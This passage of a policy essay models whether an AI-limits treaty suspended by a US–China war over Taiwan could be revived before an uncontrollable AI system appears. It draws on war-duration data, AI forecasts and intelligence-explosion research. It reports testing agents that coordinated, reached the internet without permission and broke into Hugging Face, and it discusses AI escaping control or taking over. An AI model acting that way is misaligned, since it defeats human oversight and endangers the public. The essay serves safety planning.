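The last column is t/(t + d), the upper limit for any dormancy design. If the average wait for the system is two years, there is a 60% chance that it arrives during the war, when even a perfect restart plan is useless.

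Cutting the lag by 15 months multiplies the chance of success by 1.3 if t is five years, 1.9 if it is two, and 3.5 if it is one. Preparation therefore helps most, proportionally, when the danger is closest, although the chance of success is then low even with preparation.

These inputs are illustrative, and the assumptions leave out a lot. The most serious omission is the possibility that AI decides the war. If one side won because it had built a far more capable system than its enemy, the war would end after the dangerous moment had passed. If a quarter of possible wars ended that way, the chance of reviving the agreement in time would fall from 59% to about 45%, assuming t is five years and the lag is three months.

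The formula also assumes that the danger ends on the day the agreement is revived. In practice, inspectors could need up to two years to find out what each side built during the war, and a government could keep a secret project running throughout. But the formula also assumes that someone will eventually build an uncontrollable system. If researchers might first learn how to control such systems, the chance of success is higher than the formula gives.

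### How long the war might last

The Correlates of War project is the academic dataset usually used to measure how long wars last. *Durations of wars* (freerangestats.info, 2026), by a statistician who describes himself as an amateur in military history, analyses the dataset's wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The median war lasted 139 days and the mean was 408 days. The longest, a phase of the Vietnam War, lasted more than ten years. Wars did not get longer or shorter over the period.

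If we use the historical mean of about 1.1 years instead of three, and set t to two years, the chance of reviving in time is 30% with the long lag and 57% with the short one. The ceiling rises to 64%.

The gap between the median and the mean shows that wars do not really follow an exponential pattern. Most are short and a few are very long. The longer a war has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue. The median war lasted 139 days, but wars that had already lasted 74 days typically continued for another 187, for a median total of 261 days.

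This unevenness helps revival. Suppose three quarters of wars last six months and the rest last ten and a half years, so the mean is still three years. With t at two years, the ceiling would be 59% instead of 40%, because the short wars would usually end in time and the long ones would have almost no chance of doing so anyway.

But a war between the United States and China might not resemble the average war. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) compares battle deaths with duration in 95 wars between states and finds a moderate correlation (r² = 0.45). Short wars with very large death tolls are rare in the data. The First World War lasted more than four years and the Second six. American and Chinese troops have fought one large war against each other, in Korea, from autumn 1950 until the armistice of July 1953.

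That is close to the three years in the table, but it is only one case, and China did not yet have nuclear weapons. Fear of a nuclear exchange might now push both governments to stop fighting within weeks. It might also keep the fighting at a level both sides can tolerate, so the war could last for years.

The end of a war can also be hard to date. In May 2026, freerangestats.info counted the war between Iran and the United States and Israel as still under way despite a partial ceasefire, because a blockade continued. A blockade of Taiwan could also outlast the fighting. Under the model clause, thirty days without fighting would start the countdown to revival, but a government enforcing a blockade would probably not welcome its enemy's inspectors.

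### How soon a dangerous system might arrive

Estimates of T have shortened sharply in the past few weeks, mainly because of one investigation. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, a leading American AI developer. It reviewed internal test results, computing budgets and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research.

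The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. Outsiders therefore cannot check how much of the acceleration comes from AI, which is the part that matters most for T.

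Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong signs of acceleration in three of four measures in April, but for a different reason. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

After METR's report, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the AI 2027 scenario, revised its predictions. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers if it could have only one or the other. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

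In the timing model, a 35% chance by the end of 2027 corresponds to an average wait of about 2.6 years from the date of the forecast, and a 65% chance to about 1.1 years. The two-year row of the table falls between them. This comparison treats a very capable system as an uncontrollable one, but the two could arrive at different times. Lifland and colleagues think the gap would be small, because companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher reliably follow human intentions.

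Other forecasters are less sure about 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a survey of reactions to METR's report, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year somewhat below 50%. He calls it "a realistic possibility, although unlikely" that humanity will lose the ability to change course in 2027. He reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Patel's forecast is close to the five-year row, since an exponential wait with a mean of five years has a median of about three and a half years.

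### How earlier forecasts fared

The record of past predictions supports the shorter estimates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. The public and superforecasters, people with strong records in predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less. Only company leaders tended to be too optimistic, and events they expected in six months generally took six to eighteen months.

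Todd's forecast shows how large the errors could be. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

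AI 2027 did unusually well. It described one especially fast path, and Todd reports that events have moved at 70–90% of that pace. But its authors' later forecasts have been unstable. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported almost no change. The jump to 2027 came less than three months later. Even the fastest version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to the amount of AI-driven acceleration they now infer from METR's findings.

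A planner could reasonably conclude that long estimates are not the cautious choice, since most of the recent errors came from expecting progress to be slower than it was. But a forecast that can move by a year in three months is a poor basis for choosing a single value of t. Mowshowitz similarly argues that plans in general should not need more time than 2027 allows, nor fail if the important events come later.

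All these forecasts also assume that no agreement is holding AI back, but an agreement can go dormant only if it was first in force. In the hypothetical war over Taiwan, fighting starts in March 2032, years after Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher. If the agreement had worked, it would have been delaying such a system in the years before the war.

War would then lift these limits. The chips would still exist, and 100,000 H100s could perform a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the cap, in about 12 days. Engineers would have to relearn how to train models at that scale, and the MIRI draft's ban on research into better algorithms might have greatly slowed their progress. Still, the more development an agreement had held back, the more could happen once it stopped applying, so t could easily be shorter at the start of a war in 2032 than these forecasts imply for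 a war starting today.

### How fast AI could improve itself

T depends most on whether AI can speed up AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines that possibility, using "intelligence explosion" to mean AI-driven progress that fits years of advances into months or less. The paper has 22 authors, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

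The process would be a loop in which AI systems act as extra researchers and build better systems, which can then do more research. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches experts at similar running costs, one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands these companies now employ.

Progress also gets harder as researchers use up the easy ideas. A number called r measures which effect is stronger after AI has taken over all the research. If r is below 1, the growing difficulty is stronger and progress slows. If r is exactly 1, progress stays at the same speed, and if r is above 1, it accelerates. Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise to ten times today's within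 about a year and a half.

At that pace, an 18-month revival lag would bring as much progress as 15 years do now, and even the three months in the model clause would bring two and a half years' worth. If the council revised a training cap at its first postwar meeting, the cap could be out of date by the time inspections resumed sixty days later.

Several things could interrupt the loop. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and Chan and colleagues say the limited data would rule out a software-driven explosion if experiments had to grow in step with the largest training runs. Nobody yet knows whether they must. Large training runs can also take three months or more, and some research tasks may be hard to automate.

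*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) raises another doubt by finding that an explosion needs rapid improvement in both the cost of running AI and its capability, because the slower of the two sets the speed. Many models don't separate them and treat enough copies of a weak AI as equal to one strong AI, which implies that enough first-year students could outdo a brilliant researcher. The paper also notes that researchers have no agreed way to measure how far AI research is automated.

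There are signs that the loop has begun. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) starts from METR's estimate that the pace of progress has doubled. Growth in computing power also contributes to progress but did not speed up, so algorithms must have been improving two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally, the researchers' work must have sped up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Allowing for harder problems, Cotra settles on roughly tenfold, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report. If the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

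That last step is much less secure than the others, because it requires that none of the possible bottlenecks take effect. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) includes cases where AI improves itself for a while and the gains then fizzle out. Ord also warns that self-improvement would probably speed up AI's abilities more than it sped up safety research or society's capacity to respond.

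If an intelligence explosion is possible, the danger in each month of a war will start low and climb as more AI research is automated, rather than stay constant. Short wars would then be safer than the formula implies and long ones more dangerous, so an early ceasefire would be worth more.

### Whether war would speed AI up

A government at war can spend money faster than in peacetime and order companies to cooperate. The Manhattan Project took just under three years from its creation in August 1942 to the first atomic test. But money might matter less this time. Chan and colleagues point out that AI companies are already investing more, as a share of the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined.

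Washington could get a quicker gain by pooling the chips that rival companies now use separately. A forum post, *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, estimates that this would give a single American project 2.5 times as much computing power as the leading company had. The estimate is only a rough guide because it comes from a variation on the AI 2027 scenario, not a survey of real data centres.

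War would also change what governments are willing to risk. A laboratory that spends two months testing a model before using it would face pressure to skip the tests if the enemy might be ahead. Secrecy would exclude outside examiners like METR and employees who might otherwise raise an alarm. These changes could shorten T even if AI became no more capable, because a system is easier to lose control of when fewer people are watching it.

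China has similar reasons to hurry. Its military is already working AI into autonomous systems, operational planning and battle simulations, according to Lawfare, an American publication on law and security. It is hard to tell, according to the same publication, whether Xi Jinping and other top leaders think that AI able to match people at most mental work is close. A war in which AI proved useful could convince them that it is.

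### Whether war would slow AI down

The main constraint on wartime AI development would be the loss of Taiwan's chips. David Feith, a former US National Security Council official, said in June 2026 that Taiwan's role in the AI supply chain was irreplaceable for the foreseeable future (Fan, 2026, *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*). The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* warns that a conflict in the Taiwan Strait would threaten the American AI industry.

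A blockade could stop Taiwan's chip production within weeks, without any attack on the factories. The historian Chris Miller told Fortune (2023) that all of Taiwan's chip plants need regular deliveries of spare parts, gases and chemicals from abroad. They also need electricity. Wccftech, a technology news site, cites a report that Taiwan holds only about 11 days' supply of liquefied natural gas, while TSMC, its largest chipmaker, uses more than a tenth of the island's electricity. TSMC is building factories in Arizona and plans to invest another $100 billion there, according to AFP's *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC to invest another $100bn in Arizona fabs* (2026), so the loss might be smaller in a war in the 2030s than in one next year.

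The forum post estimates that an invasion would cut the flow of new computing power to American AI companies by a factor of 12 to 18, but they would keep the chips they already have. If the United States started the war with the equivalent of 5 million H100 chips and would have doubled that number each year in peacetime, it would have about 6 million after three years of war, instead of 40 million.

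Algorithms might also continue to improve, and if they still cut the computation needed by a factor of three each year, the two effects together would make those chips about 32 times as useful as the original stock. In peacetime, the gain over three years would have been about 216-fold, and it would have reached 32-fold in just under two years. On these numbers, three years of war would produce roughly as much progress as two years of peace.

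The calculation leaves out bombed data centres, damaged power grids and shortages of computing power for experiments, all of which would slow progress further. It also leaves out the pooling of American chips into one project, which would speed progress up. For roughly the first year and a half of the war, the combined project would have more chips than the leading company would have had in peacetime. After that, it would have fewer.

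In the timing model, if war doubled t from two years to four, the chance of reviving in time with an 18-month lag would rise from 19% to about 39%. That is higher than the chance with a well-prepared three-month restart and no slowdown. If war halved t to one year, the chance with an 18-month lag would drop to 6%.

A war over Taiwan would probably slow AI if progress depended mainly on buying more chips. But in a software-driven intelligence explosion, laboratories would improve their models with the chips they already had, so losing access to new ones would matter less. War would therefore slow AI least when T was shortest. Drafters should not count on the destruction of Taiwan's factories to give them more time.

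### Whether dormancy is useless in the critical period

A sceptic could accept every historical lesson about treaties and still think the plan fails when the limits are most needed. The limits exist to restrain the United States and China while a dangerous system is within reach. War suspends them and gives both countries a new reason to build the system. If the system is a year away and wars last three years on average, the limits have only a one-in-four chance of returning before it is built, even if they restart the moment the war ends.

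War may also be most likely when T is shortest. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that its rivals might attack first to prevent this. Such a war would be about AI, so neither side would restore limits on AI before settling the dispute that started it.

This argument is strong against a plan that relies on revival alone, but weaker against having a plan at all, because the war might be short. Suppose the war lasts 139 days, the historical median, and an uncontrollable system would appear one year after the war began. If reviving the agreement took 18 months from the end of the war, it would return more than ten months too late. If revival took three months, inspectors would be back more than four months before the system appeared, when they could still find a large training run in progress and their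 governments could still stop it.

The war might also fall outside the critical period. Governments could fight over Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AI, while a dangerous system is still far off. Even a slow revival would then probably come in time. A faster one would still help, because each side would have less time to expand its secret projects before the inspectors returned.

The agreement's usefulness is harder to judge if dangerous systems existed before the war or the war produced the first one. Mowshowitz distinguishes the date when a system with a given ability first exists from the date when people can no longer change the outcome. In 2026, OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents on hacking tasks when they coordinated, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Chan and colleagues treat this as an early example of AI escaping its intended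 limits, but people could still investigate it afterwards.

A more capable system might likewise escape without winning immediately. The two governments would then need to tell each other what to look for, shut down the computers running its copies, and stop anyone from training another like it. A revived agreement could supply the inspectors, the chip register and the contacts. None of this would help if the system could quickly outmanoeuvre both governments, which is the outcome the MIRI draft was written to prevent.

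### Where to spend the effort

The timing model can also compare ways of spending effort. With an average war of three years, an average wait of two years and an 18-month lag, the chance that revival comes in time is 19%. Cutting the lag to three months raises it to 35%. With the lag still at 18 months, extending the average wait by a year raises the chance to 30%, while shortening the average war by a year raises it only to 24%. Once the lag is down to three months, cutting it to one adds only about three percentage points.

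Lowering the chance of war can help as much as preparing for a fast restart. Suppose the chance of war in the critical period is 20%. With the slow restart, the chance that a war happens and revival comes too late is about 16%. The fast restart reduces this to 13%. Lowering the chance of war to 16% would have the same effect even with the slow restart, and would also save many lives.

The people drafting an AI agreement have little influence over whether China blockades Taiwan, but they can write a restart clause in an afternoon and fund a caretaker secretariat for less than the price of 4,000 AI chips. Preparing for a restart is worthwhile because it costs so little, even though the benefit may be modest.

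The drafters' bargaining power is scarcer than their money, and they should use more of it to secure the limits that operate during the war. In the model clause, that means the ceiling of 10^25 FLOP on wartime training runs. If both sides respected this ceiling for even part of the war, T could lengthen. The limit on neutral countries' chip sales would have a similar effect, as would a tested channel for warning the enemy about an escaped model.

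Governments could also lengthen T by reducing the number of chips available to belligerents before any war. If dismantling AI chips and chip factories gave the decade of warning that Scher and colleagues think possible, t would be about ten years, and even the slow restart would have a 66% chance of coming in time. Few governments would give up so much computing power in peacetime, but retiring even part of the stock would leave less to switch back on if war began.

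Chan and colleagues argue that governments must prepare before an intelligence explosion, because progress during one would be too fast for normal policymaking. They recommend war games, among other measures. One useful game would have American and Chinese officials suspend the inspections partway through an intelligence explosion, then decide whether to keep the training ceiling when each suspects the other of breaking it. If neither team keeps it, the drafters will know that their wartime limits need more work than their restart clause.
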